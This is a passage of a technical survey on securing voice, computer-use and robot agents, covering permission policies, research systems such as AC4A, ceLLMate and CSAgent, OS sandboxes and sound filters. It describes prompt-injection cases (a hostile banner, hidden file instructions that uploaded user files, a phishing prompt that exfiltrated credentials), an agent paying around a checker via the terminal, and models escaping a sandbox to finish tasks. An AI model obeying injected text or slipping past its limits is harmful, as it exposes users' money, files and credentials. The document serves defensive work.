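# Security and permission control for voice, computer-use and robot agents

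## How voice, computer-use and robot agents act, and how they go wrong

Voice agents, computer-use agents and robot agents are AI systems that take in sound, screen images or camera pictures and act on them as events unfold. A voice agent takes speech as input and can use tools as well as reply, for example to book a table or transfer money. A computer-use agent operates software by reading the screen, clicking and typing, as a person would. A robot agent moves an arm or a whole body through a room, usually on a spoken or written instruction.

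Securing such an agent means keeping outsiders from steering it and keeping it within what its owner has allowed, even when nobody is attacking and the model simply makes a mistake. A chatbot's mistakes mostly remain text. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists deleted files, leaked secrets, unintended transfers and persistent bad settings as possible results of the same mistakes in live software.

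### Sensing, deciding, acting

All three agents run the same loop. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi et al., 2025), a Microsoft study, breaks it into five steps. The agent captures a view of its surroundings, such as a screenshot. It combines that view with the task instructions, its memory and the history so far. The model reasons about what to do next. It emits a command, such as a click, which a separate program, the orchestrator, executes. The agent then observes the effect and repeats the loop until the task is complete. The same description fits voice agents and robots if a microphone or camera replaces the screenshot and a tool call or motor command replaces the click.

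Chen, Liu and colleagues write the loop as a policy, π(a_t | h_t, o_t, g, c), which is the probability that the agent chooses action a at step t, given its internal state h, its latest observation o, the user's goal g and the user's constraints c. The observation is always partial and may be out of date. It also mixes material with very different levels of authority: the user's own words, ordinary interface text, retrieved documents, and sometimes content that an attacker wrote. The formula separates g from o, but a language model usually receives both in one stream of input. Much of the security problem arises because the model then has to infer which words carry the user's authority.

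An agent that calls named functions is relatively easy to control. Suppose its only tool is send_email(to, subject, body). The function name identifies the action, and the arguments give the details. A developer can write a rule, outside the model, that blocks any call with a "to" address outside the company, and the rule works however badly the model reasons. It wouldn't stop a foolish message to a colleague, but the full action can be checked before it happens. Voice, computer-use and robot agents each lack some part of this advantage.

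### Voice agents

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three generations of the company's voice systems. The original ChatGPT Voice chained three models: one transcribed the speech, a language model wrote an answer, and a third read it aloud. This design, called a cascade, is slow and loses the speaker's tone and timing in transcription. The next system, Advanced Voice Mode, processed and generated audio in a single model but still waited for the user to stop talking. It judged the end of a turn by silence, so it could mistake a thinking pause or a background noise for the end of the request. GPT‑Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning that it listens and speaks at the same time. It decides many times a second whether to talk, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool.

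A voice agent's design determines what a defender can inspect. A cascade produces a transcript between its stages, which a filter can read. In their survey *Voice Agents*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that such intermediate outputs make errors easier to locate. They add that when a single model takes in sound and produces sound, an observer may be unable to tell whether the system made a decision wrongly or never made it at all.

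GPT‑Live restores one clear boundary because its voice model hands harder work to another model. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that audio travels on its own fast path while tool use and application logic run separately, so a developer can change tools and policies without touching the conversation. In September, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) introduced the developer version, which can hand work to GPT‑6 Astra or a model from another company. Yelp already uses this setup to answer calls about reservations and food orders. A permission check at the hand-over can read a structured request, much as it would for send_email.

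Checking the fields of a tool call does not show whether the speaker has finished. Suppose a caller says "send the contract to Dana Reyes", hesitates, and adds "sorry, Dana Ruiz". Before the correction, the agent may already have prepared an email call that passes every rule about its fields but has the wrong recipient. The designer therefore has to set a commitment boundary, the point at which a provisional reading of speech becomes stored state, a plan or a request ready to execute. Uberti and Malkani report that in GPT‑Live, the text, timing and speaker of the newest message can all change as more sound arrives, and the system keeps a speculative view of the conversation beside the authoritative one. Xu and colleagues treat stopping the agent's speech and cancelling a prepared action as separate decisions, so an agent that stops talking when interrupted may still send the contract.

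### Computer-use agents

With computer use, the action itself becomes hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes a loop for developers in which a program sends the task to the model, receives a list of actions, runs them in order and sends back a screenshot, repeating until the model returns no more actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes the same pattern for the Claude models. There, a typical request from the model contains only the name left_click and a pair of coordinates, such as 640 and 60.

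The effect of click(640, 60) depends on what is on the screen. The same coordinates might hit a search box on one page and "Delete account" on another. The target can change even on a single page if a dialog opens during the observation-to-action gap, the time between the agent's last look at the screen and the click. The rule that guarded send_email can't be applied here unless the checker also looks at the screen and determines independently what is under the pointer. Batches make checking harder because Claude can return a click, some typing and a new screenshot as one group for the program to run in sequence, so the typing goes into a screen that neither the model nor any checker has seen yet.

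An agent can recover some of the lost meaning by reading a structured description of the interface. Many programs expose one for screen readers, and web pages have an underlying tree of labelled elements. The agent can then refer to a button by name instead of by position. Chen, Liu and colleagues rate such descriptions as precise where they exist and unreliable where software draws its own graphics or streams its picture from elsewhere. An agent can also write code instead of using the pointer. In an example published by OpenAI, GPT‑6 Astra controls a browser by writing JavaScript. Code is easier to log and review than a list of coordinates. However, each step can do more, since one command can change many files, though a click that confirms a deletion can be just as dangerous.

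These agents are now ordinary products. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot gained control of desktop applications on macOS and Windows in October 2026, as a public preview. GitHub (2026) promotes the feature partly for old software that an agent can't operate any other way. Google followed in November with the Gemini app on the Mac, which navigates apps and websites for the user, according to *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026). For developers, Google's *Computer use* covers Gemini 4, which returns a stated reason with each action it proposes. Voice and computer-use agents have also begun to merge. Since the summer, ChatGPT Voice has been able to control the user's computer through the desktop app, so even an unfinished spoken sentence can now lead to a click at specific screen coordinates.

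### Robots

Language models drive robots in two ways. In one, the model acts as a planner, choosing the robot's next step without controlling its motors directly. Xu and colleagues cite SayCan, which Google researchers presented in 2022. SayCan gives the robot a library of skills such as "find a sponge" or "go to the table". For each skill, the language model estimates how useful it would be as the next step, and a learned value function estimates how likely the robot is to succeed at it from its current position. SayCan multiplies the two numbers, runs the skill with the highest product, adds it to the history and scores the list again. Suppose "pick up the sponge" scores 0.6 for usefulness but 0.1 for feasibility, because no sponge is in view. Its product is 0.06, so SayCan ranks it below "find a sponge", which scores 0.3 and 0.9 for a product of 0.27.

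Skill names help a defender, as function names do, because a rule can forbid "open the medicine cabinet" outright. However, the name doesn't specify the path the robot's arm will take to the cabinet.

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction in words directly into robot movements, without using the library. Its output is typically a stream of small changes in the gripper's position and rotation. As with click(x, y), the command alone doesn't show whether the action is safe. "Two centimetres forward" is harmless over an empty table but harmful if a hand is in the way. Unless the designers add a written plan, there is also no intermediate text to check.

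A robot's actions are often harder to undo than a program's. If a robot clearing a table knocks a glass over the edge, reversing the motion returns the arm to where it started, but the glass stays broken. Some software actions, such as sending an email, are also irreversible, but a program can often hold a draft, keep a backup or restore an earlier version. A robot can't hold a movement as a draft once the motors start. Xu and colleagues note that sensors make the consequences of a robot's action easier to observe than those of a call to a remote service, but that it is harder to reverse the action or let a person take over. A robot that takes spoken orders also shares the voice agent's problems, and a correction such as "no, the other one" may arrive when the arm is already moving.

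### Attack, error and misuse

Harm can come from an outside attacker, the agent's own error or the user, and a defence against one of these may not protect against the others.

Jones and colleagues assume a remote attacker who cannot tamper with the agent's platform or the model's weights but can plant content in the web pages, linked files, screen layouts and tool outputs that the agent reads. The attacker mainly uses prompt injection, which means placing content in the agent's input so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Anthropic warns its customers that text on a web page or inside an image may override what the user asked for. A voice agent could pick up an injected instruction from a loudspeaker, and a robot could read one on a printed sign. *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, to include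 hostile commands in the user's own prompt, which it calls "direct" injection. The narrower definition is more useful to a defender, because the agent is supposed to follow instructions from the user but not from a third party.

Some attacks contain no instructions. For example, a web page can place a deceptive element over a button so that the agent clicks something else while still pursuing its original goal.

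An agent can make errors without any attacker involved. The model may misread an icon, run steps in the wrong order, put the wrong value into a call or invent a fact. Chen, Wu and colleagues include all of these in their catalogue of internal threats. Chen, Liu and colleagues worry more about a less noticeable failure on long tasks, in which the agent loses a constraint such as "draft, do not send" and carries on competently without it. Misoperation is the general term for a wrong or harmful action by the agent, whether or not an attacker is involved. The term doesn't specify the cause, which is often still unknown in the first hour after an incident.

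In misuse, the user wants the agent to cause harm. For example, they might direct it to find and exploit security flaws in other people's websites. A safeguard that relies on the user's approval won't prevent this, because the user will approve.

Any of the three can lead to unauthorised access, which is the use of data, accounts or devices without permission from someone entitled to give it. Such access often looks authorised. A computer-use agent commonly works in a session where the user has already logged in, and in the deployments Jones and colleagues consider, nobody has to log in again between tasks. If an attacker induces the agent to make a payment, the bank receives valid credentials and has little means of telling the agent's click from the customer's. For voice agents, Xu and colleagues observe that recognising a speaker does not settle whether that speaker may order the action.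 A system can identify a child's voice correctly and still be wrong to unlock the front door.

Chen, Liu and colleagues describe a case in which an unsafe export could have several causes. A user asks an agent to download one invoice from a customer portal, and a malicious banner on the page tells the agent to export the full session history. The agent has broad permission to upload files to the cloud and can do so without approval. If the agent adopts the banner's instruction as its plan, the attacker has replaced its goal. If the agent is still trying to get the invoice and the broad permission lets an unsafe export through, most of the fault lies in how someone configured the agent. The banner may also have played no part, and the agent may have exported extra files because it interpreted the task too broadly. A filter that catches the banner would not prevent the export in this third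 case. Withholding the upload permission would prevent it in all three, but would do little to stop a user from sending the agent to fetch another customer's invoices.

### Where a control can sit

A defender can intervene at each step of the loop, and also before it starts and after it ends.

| Point | What a control does there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Limits the accounts, files, tools and devices within reach to what the task needs (least privilege) | The invoice agent gets a browser profile with a single login |
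| Input | Removes or flags suspect sound, text and images | Anthropic runs classifiers over screenshots to spot injected instructions |
| Source of the command | Settles whose words count as orders | A voice agent ignores a purchase request from the television |
| Plan | Fixes the steps before the agent reads untrusted content | A web page can supply a price but cannot add a purchase |
| Proposed action | Compares the action with the permission policy, the stated rules on what the agent may do | Google has a safety system that can mark an action as allowed, needing confirmation or blocked |
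| Approval | Lets a person, or a reviewing model in that person's place, allow or refuse | Copilot asks before it takes control of an app, as GitHub describes |
| Execution | Confirms that the target is still the one the agent saw; caps speed, force and range | A robot's controller rejects a movement that would leave the work area |
| Afterwards | Compares the result with the request, keeps a log, reverses what it can, halts the agent | The agent reopens the calendar to see that the right meeting moved |

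How well a limit on an agent holds depends partly on which program enforces it. In the developer tools from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the model only proposes a click and the developer's own code performs it, so that code can refuse. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a screenshot, they steer the model to check whether the instruction really came from the user. This check can fail if the model judges wrongly, whereas withholding a permission from the agent doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

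Chen, Liu and colleagues rank the controls that operate during a session from weakest to strongest: logging alone, verification after the action, a preview of the plan, confirmation of each step, and approval for high-impact actions. They would choose among these based on the damage a wrong action could do, as well as the difficulty of the task. A bank transfer that takes one click can put more at risk than formatting a long spreadsheet in fifty steps.

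## Setting what the agent may reach

A permission policy should begin with the effects that matter outside the agent, such as money leaving an account or a door opening, because a rule that names a particular button covers only that button. Most policies for voice, computer-use and robot agents need entries for at least paying, sending, deleting and unlocking. The owner then adds whatever else could do damage, such as changing who can open a shared folder or driving a robot into a room where people are working.

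The next step is to list every route by which the agent could cause each effect. Besides the screen, an agent may have a command line, where it types instructions to the operating system, and application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program calls another. It may also be able to trigger a script that someone else wrote. The table lists some routes for an imaginary small firm with a connected lock on its office door.

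| Effect | Screen | Command line | API | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a supplier | "Pay" on the bank's website | Payment command in the accounting package | Request to the bank with a stored key | Nightly job that pays every invoice in an "approved" folder |
| Send a file outside | Webmail, or a "Share" dialog | Upload command | Request to the mail service | Folder that copies itself to a shared drive |
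| Delete records | "Delete" in the customer database | Delete command | Request to the database | Clean-up job that empties a folder |
| Unlock the door | Button in the lock's app | Command to the building's control hub | Request to the lock maker's service | Automation that opens the door when a certain phone arrives |

A voice agent usually works through APIs, but a robot with a gripper can also turn a latch physically, which no software check on the lock can detect.

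### Every route to the same effect

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, build such a list by starting where an effect becomes permanent, such as the ledger that records a payment, and tracing back every route by which a request can get there. Each route has a named entry point and a named checkpoint. A program then treats the routes as a graph and deletes the checkpoint. If a request can still get from an entry point to the ledger, some route avoids the checkpoint, and the program rejects the list.

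Suppose the firm lets an agent handle supplier invoices but forbids it to pay more than €200 without the owner's approval. To enforce this, the developer adds a checker that reads the amount on the bank's payment page and blocks the click on "Pay" if it exceeds €200. When an invoice for €900 arrives, the checker blocks the click. But the agent also has a terminal, where it can run the accounting package's payment command using a stored key. The command draws on the same bank account without opening the payment page, so the checker never runs and the €900 goes out.

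An agent can get outside its limits even without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes cases where Claude models escaped a sandbox (a restricted area for running programs) to finish a task.

An agent can still cause a payment after losing its payment command. It could call the bank's API, whose key may sit in a configuration file that the agent can read. It can also move the invoice into the "approved" folder, and the nightly job will pay it a few hours later. A reviewer could easily miss this second route because moving a file doesn't look like a payment.

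The firm should first remove the routes that the task doesn't need. If the agent only prepares invoices, it doesn't need the terminal, the key or write access to the folder. Any remaining route should pass through one check, which receives the payee, amount and account in the same form however the request arrived. The check is best placed just before the payment is sent. A payment limit on the bank account itself would apply even to a route that nobody had listed. The limit should also cover the day's total, since otherwise five payments of €180 would settle the invoice.

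A shared check still leaves a gap between approval and payment. Zhu and Wang's protocol handles every request in two steps. In the first, prepare, software translates the request into a fixed record of ten fields, including the recipient, quantity and purpose. It compares the record with what the user has granted and issues a ticket. In the second, commit, software right beside the ledger translates the request again and compares everything with the ticket.

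Suppose the owner approves the €900 payment on screen and the agent then presents the ticket through the command line. The software cancels the ticket and the agent has to prepare the payment again, because the command may have different defaults, such as paying from another account. The software also refuses to pay if the supplier's bank details have changed since the approval. If the payment goes out but the confirmation gets lost, the protocol reports the outcome as indeterminate. The agent then has to look up what happened, and repeating the same request can't cause a second payment.

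Harm can also come from a combination of permitted steps. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to email people outside the firm, even though nobody has approved sending the file out. Zhu and Wang label what the agent reads. If a later message to an outsider draws on a confidential item, their software treats this as disclosure, a separate effect that needs its own permission.

The design was tested on 1,732 constructed scenarios with 12 kinds of effect. Each effect could be reached by five routes: the four in the table and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools. A guard on only one interface gave the right answer in 33.3% of the scenarios. A shared policy across all the interfaces raised this to 83.1%, and the remaining errors all involved a switched route, a change after approval or a harmful combination. The full protocol got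 every scenario right, but this is weak evidence of how it would perform with live agents, because the scenarios follow the protocol's own rules and no model took part. The comparison is more useful for showing which faults each part of the check catches.

Zhu and Wang also assume in their proofs that the list of routes is complete. An unrestricted command line makes a complete list hard to produce, because a single command can do almost anything. They would either restrict the command line to a fixed set of operations or exclude it from the protocol's guarantees. A firm that wants the guarantees to cover its payments then could not give the agent an unrestricted command line.

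### How to state, derive and enforce the rules

Once the owner knows the effects and routes, the rules need a form that software can apply. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 systems proposed between 2024 and mid-2026 that let different users set different permissions. It classifies each system by how the user states a rule, how the system derives the version it will apply, and what enforces that version.

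The owner could write the €200 limit in plain English, which is easy but may be ambiguous. Neither a phone-style menu offering "always", "once" or "never" nor security labels, which mark data as public or private, can express an amount. A structured rule can compare the amount with 200. AgentSpec, one of the 21 systems, accepts any program the user writes, though few owners could check such a program for mistakes.

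The permissions that the software applies may differ from what the user stated. Some systems use the user's choice exactly or translate it by a fixed procedure. Others use a model to turn the user's sentence into a formal rule. Still others predict the permissions from the task and its context, without asking the user for a rule. Prediction saves the user the most work, but a wrong guess can grant access that the user never considered.

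An ordinary program can enforce the limit by comparing the amount with it, and it gives the same answer every time. A model can take account of circumstances that the rule's author didn't foresee, but an attacker may be able to mislead it. Some systems have a model write new enforcement code for each task. Michael and Roesner don't count these systems as deterministic, partly because injected text may reach the model while it is writing the code.

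Of the 21 systems, 12 keep the user's workload low, 11 define their rules formally, and 12 enforce them deterministically, but none does all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. The five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried did better on changing permissions but relied heavily on approval prompts.

For most developers, the safest approach is probably a structured rule that the user confirms and an ordinary program enforces. AC4A, ceLLMate and CSAgent each offer part of this, and they enforce rules in different places.

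| System | Where the check sits | What the user does | Where the rules come from | What enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC4A | API calls and parts of web pages | Picks permissions from a menu or describes them in words | The user's exact choice, or a model's translation or prediction | Functions that each application supplies |
| ceLLMate | Requests leaving the browser | Confirms or edits a proposed set | A model selects from prewritten policies | A browser extension, without a model |
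| CSAgent | A service in the operating system | States the task only | A model drafts them before release; another picks the user's intent during the task | A fixed program |

### AC4A: permissions on data and services

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the things an agent uses, called resources, so one permission can cover both API calls and web pages. Each application arranges its resources in a tree. In a calendar, for example, a year contains months and a month contains days. A permission pairs a place in the tree with an action, such as Year(2026)::Month(June) with "read".

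When the agent calls an API, a function that the application supplies works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A then subtracts what the user has granted:

resource_difference(Need, Have) ⇒ Remaining

AC4A subtracts each permission the agent has been granted from the access a call needs, and allows the call only if nothing remains. If the agent tries to read June and July in a calendar but has permission only for June, July remains and AC4A blocks the call. Errors in the subtraction may block a legitimate call but must never allow an unauthorized one. AC4A checks each action separately, so permission to read June doesn't let the agent create an event in June.

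AC4A uses a configuration file to link parts of a web page to resources. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A hides any part that the agent lacks permission for. In a demonstration with Outlook and Expedia, an agent with permission to read the June calendar couldn't read July's or add an event. It could search for flights once it had permission to read them, but it couldn't book one until the user granted permission for that booking. It needed separate permission to read the credit card. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests themselves, so the demonstration doesn't measure how often attacks would succeed.

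AC4A can't yet apply the €200 limit directly, so the developer would have to define "checkout under €200" as a separate resource. Permissions also stay in force until someone removes them, so an agent given write access to a date to move one meeting could later delete another.

According to Sharma and Grossman, AC4A's most serious practical limitation is that someone has to write and maintain the mappings. Any part of a page that matches no entry in the configuration file stays visible, so a site redesign can expose a control that AC4A used to cover.

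### ceLLMate: permissions on browser requests

Rules on individual browser commands are easy to bypass. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) blocked an agent from navigating directly to a website, but it could still reach the site by searching for it and clicking the result. Their browser extension, ceLLMate, ignores clicks and inspects the HTTP requests that the browser sends to websites.

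An agent can make a purchase through many combinations of clicks and keystrokes, but the browser still has to send the shop a request to place the order. The shop's developers would publish an "agent sitemap" that matches each important request to a plain name, such as PlaceOrder. A policy can then permit PlaceOrder only if the total is $50 or less.

An agent could get around the purchase rule by placing two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also count requests and permit only one. On Amazon, the order request doesn't include the total, so the extension has to read it from the page, where it may be out of date if the agent has just changed a quantity. As an interim fix, Meng and colleagues slow the agent's actions to give the page time to update.

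For each task, a language model selects the narrowest suitable set of prewritten policies and fills in values such as the spending limit. It reads the user's request and the policy descriptions but no web pages, so instructions on a page can't widen the agent's permissions. The user then confirms or edits the selection, which stays fixed until the user changes it.

Meng and colleagues tested the selection on 209 tasks with three models from 2025. Each model chose exactly the right policies in at least 94% of tasks for every type of website. The models made more mistakes with values, getting both the policies and the values right in 81% to 97% of the 32 shopping tasks that needed a value. In one case, a model mistook an instruction about a wishlist for one about a shopping cart. A user who reads the confirmation may catch such an error.

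To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that simulated an attacker with full control of the agent on GitLab, a site for managing code. The scripts tried to take steps such as deleting projects and creating access tokens, and ceLLMate blocked all 12. The test didn't depend on a model resisting the attack, so newer models don't make the result out of date. However, every script attempted something the policy forbade. An agent with permission to comment on a GitLab issue could still paste a password into the comment, because ceLLMate doesn't check what comments contain.

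The extension added about one to two seconds to a 14-second browsing test. A bigger obstacle is that websites would have to publish the sitemaps and keep them up to date. Meng and colleagues wrote theirs for GitLab by hand, and actions missing from a sitemap get no added protection. In the invoice example, ceLLMate could stop the €900 payment on the bank's website, but not the payment command in the terminal, which doesn't go through the browser.

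### CSAgent: permissions that depend on the user's purpose

CSAgent, described in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025), extends the check to the command line. It places the check in an operating-system service that the agent's software must consult before each API call, typed command or click. A command such as click(640, 60) gives only coordinates, so the service looks up which element lies under them and which function that element triggers. This works at least in apps that expose a structured description of their interface.

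CSAgent sorts functions into normal, conditional and dangerous. It allows normal ones, such as reading the system time, and always requires the user's confirmation for dangerous ones, such as resetting the system. The rules for conditional functions depend on the user's purpose. If the user asks to delete a specific file, the request must mention that file and the file must not be critical to the system. If the user asks for duplicates to be cleared out in general, the service must verify that the files are duplicates or outdated and that a recent backup exists.

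The same method works for the office door. For a remote unlocking, CSAgent would require verification of the user's identity. For automatic unlocking, the user would have to be moving towards or away from the door, with all security systems working. Written formally, CSAgent permits a conditional function f under intent i only if

∀ rule ∈ P_f(i): validate(rule.constraint, CV) = true

P_f(i) is the policy for that function and intent. CV, the context vector, contains the current facts from the user's request, the device and the agent's history. Every rule in the policy must hold.

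Before the software is released, a model drafts the policies from the app's documentation or source code, and developers can correct them. Gong and colleagues prefer this to writing policies during each task because models are inconsistent. Even at the setting that minimises randomness, policies that a model wrote repeatedly for the same functions had an average similarity of only 0.76, where 1 would mean identical.

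On AgentDojo, a set of prompt-injection tests for API agents, CSAgent cut the attack success rate from 47.18% to 1.97%. With CSAgent, the rate was 0.11% in a command-line test and 1.21% in a test on Android apps. Gong and colleagues built the cases for those two tests by pairing user requests with actions that didn't fit them. They report that CSAgent blocks more than 99.36% of attacks, based on the geometric mean of the three rates, which the very low command-line result pulls down sharply. A plain average gives about 98.9%. The agents ran on older models, DeepSeek-V3 from December 2024 and Seed1.6 from 2025. An attacker who studied CSAgent's rules might also succeed more often.

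CSAgent also blocked some legitimate work. Under attack, agents on AgentDojo completed 35.48% of their original tasks with CSAgent, compared with 53.75% without it. Gong and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to tasks that relied on emails and web pages, which they had marked as untrusted. In real use, a person could approve some of the blocked steps.

Gong and colleagues also offer a proof that CSAgent never carries out an unsafe operation, but for conditional functions the proof defines "safe" as satisfying the policy, so it can't reveal a danger that the policy's author missed. In the invoice example, CSAgent could check both the payment command and the agent's attempt to move the invoice into the "approved" folder, but it would stop the move only if the policy's author had realised that moving the file leads to a payment.

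### Operating-system and browser controls

AC4A, ceLLMate and CSAgent are research prototypes, but the operating system already offers some controls. According to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*, a Mac app needs the user's consent to open files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive or network volumes. The user must grant access to the whole disk separately, in System Settings. Apps also need consent to use accessibility and automation, so that they can't use them to bypass other protections. A computer-use agent generally needs accessibility permission to click and type in other programs, so the user should treat that request as seriously as a request for files.

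Full Disk Access became a particular concern in autumn 2026. AppleInsider's *Apple moves to protect private Mac data from overreaching AI apps* (2026) describes AI apps that can reach far beyond the data their users mean to share, and Apple's decision to require clearer consent. In November, *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* (Dent, 2026) reported Apple's steps to limit agents' access to the disk. In December, *The Reason Apple Doesn't Want You Handing Your Mac's Full Disk Access* (Bonnett, 2026) reported that Apple strongly advises against giving agents Full Disk Access.

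macOS 27 also restricts what a program can reach through the command line. A developer's note, *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, records that Terminal lost access to the folder where Firefox keeps its user profile. The protection covers a hand-picked set of apps, so an owner shouldn't assume that it includes every program with sensitive data. The same release moved the user's database of privacy permissions, so that a program with Full Disk Access can no longer change those permissions.

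Windows has a setting called "Experimental agentic features", which is off by default. Turning it on lets agents work in the Documents, Desktop, Downloads and Pictures folders, according to *AI apps want the keys to your computer* (Komando, 2026). An owner who wants an agent to handle a single folder of invoices would be giving it access to far more than the task needs.

Sharma and Grossman explain that Android apps declare the permissions they need, and the system asks the user to approve dangerous ones while the app is running. Google introduced Agent Origin Sets in 2025 to control which websites a browser agent can use. Meng and colleagues criticise them for offering only read-only and read-write access, which is too coarse to let an agent fill a shopping basket but stop it from paying.

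App and file permissions apply to a program whatever task it is doing, so an agent with access to the Documents folder keeps that access while it books a restaurant. Denying access to a folder also doesn't limit what the agent can do in an online account where the user is already logged in. The owner can reduce that risk by giving the agent a separate browser profile and an account with fewer rights.

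### Sandboxes, virtual machines and network limits

A developer can also run the agent's code in an isolated environment that contains only the files and connections it needs. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's own files. Claude Code, a programming agent, works on the developer's computer. Its sandbox permits reading, restricts writing to the project folder and blocks the network by default. Adding this sandbox cut the number of permission prompts by 84%.

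Claude Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic doesn't expect its users to judge whether a shell command is safe. The original version ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. On the host computer, it could access only the folder the user had selected and Claude's settings folder. Passwords and other credentials stay in the host's keychain. The virtual machine gets a token with limited rights for the session, and revoking that token doesn't affect the user's own access.

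Cowork offers three ways to connect, or mount, a folder: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The invoice firm could make its archive read-only and let the agent write but not delete drafts in another folder. An approved folder may contain a symbolic link, a kind of shortcut, to a file elsewhere, so the software must follow the link before it decides whether the file is in an approved folder.

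Anthropic later moved Cowork's control loop out of the virtual machine, because any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Code that Claude writes still runs inside it. Local MCP servers, the programs that connect Claude to other tools on the computer, also moved to the host. The virtual machine no longer restricts what they do, so administrators have to vet them like any other installed software.

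Isolation is useful because training a model to resist attacks still leaves some failures. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. These figures are out of date because newer models have replaced Opus 4.7, but isolation helps whatever the current rates are. Code inside a virtual machine can't leak a password that never enters it, however often the attacker tries.

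Anthropic's own boundaries have failed in several ways. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws that let code run in Claude Code before the user agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a downloaded project contained a settings file with a command for Claude Code to run. Claude Code read the file during start-up and ran the command before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading or running anything from the project's settings.

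In February 2026, a researcher on an internal security exercise emailed an Anthropic employee a prompt and persuaded them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like a list of routine set-up steps, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. These runs tested only one prompt, so they don't give a general attack success rate.

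The case still shows a weakness in any defence that looks for instructions from strangers, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped it, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking the outgoing message.

Network limits can fail too, as one did in Claude Cowork. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its list of approved addresses included them. An attacker's file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The network filter let the files through because they were going to an approved address. Anthropic now runs a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests with the session's own token.

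Approving an address gives the agent access to every function available there. The developer should list those functions as routes in the permission policy, just as they would list a terminal command that makes payments. Anthropic reports that the established isolation software it used held up, while the filter it wrote itself failed.

Isolation also creates a problem for security teams, because the software companies often install to detect signs of an attack on each computer couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

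The start-up flaws and the phishing exercise involved Claude Code, so they are evidence about coding agents, though the phishing lesson applies to any agent that can read secrets and send data out. The upload and the monitoring problem involved Cowork, which handles ordinary office files. None of the four involved a voice agent, a robot or an agent clicking through a live desktop.

A virtual machine can contain a computer-use agent only if the programs the agent operates also run inside the machine. Even then, an agent that can reach a bank's website could pay a €900 invoice, so the payment needs a separate check.

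## Filtering speech and other sound

A sound filter is meant to stop outsiders from misleading a voice agent, whereas permissions limit the damage a misled agent can do. Suppose the owner of the invoice firm asks a voice agent to summarise a supplier's voicemail. The model receives both the request and the voicemail as sound, so it may follow a command hidden in the voicemail when it should only summarise the recording.

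### What a filter can inspect

| What the filter inspects | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sound wave | A second voice, ultrasound, a gunshot or a scream | Changes that resemble ordinary room echo |
| Transcript | Spoken words that make a suspicious request | Wordless sounds, the speaker's identity, and any signal that only the audio model responds to |
| Model internals | Unusual dependence on the recording | Attacks tuned to look normal |
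| Reply | An answer that doesn't fit the request | A wrong answer that looks plausible, such as a refusal |

Transcripts are the easiest to filter because developers can reuse detectors built for text. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes a proxy, a program that sits between an app and its voice model, which can check each turn for signs of prompt injection and block suspicious turns before the model processes them. One of LiteLLM's examples is a blocked keyword, which an attacker can avoid by using other words. Trained detectors also perform poorly on reworded attacks. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), an automatic rewriter raised the share of injections that one detector, Prompt-Guard-2, missed from 59% to 99%.

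Better text detectors wouldn't solve the problem for a model that takes in sound directly, because they read a transcript written by a separate speech recogniser. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* tells developers to treat this transcript as a rough guide, since the voice model may have interpreted the sound differently. An attacker can exploit the difference. For example, the recogniser might transcribe an altered voicemail as a polite payment reminder, which gives the filter nothing to flag, while the audio model responds to a signal that contains no words. A cascade avoids this mismatch because its language model acts on the same transcript that the filter reads. An attacker could still fool the recogniser, but the false command would appear in the transcript, where the filter might catch it.

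*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) runs a sound-wave detector and a transcript filter in parallel and combines their scores. For example, a rule could block a clip only if the first detects a child's voice and the second detects sexual content. Averaged over seven test sets, AudioGuard judged 87% of clips correctly, compared with 74% for Gemini 3 acting as a judge. The gap was widest, at 83% to 36%, on speech where the risk came from the voice and the words together. However, AudioGuard looks for harmful content, which a hidden command to forward a calendar may not contain.

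### AudioHijack

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) presents AudioHijack, an attack that sends the model a signal that may not appear in a transcript. The attacker is a third party who controls only a recording and can't see or change what the user asks. The user might upload the recording, another participant might play it in a meeting, or an agent might download it without the user's knowledge.

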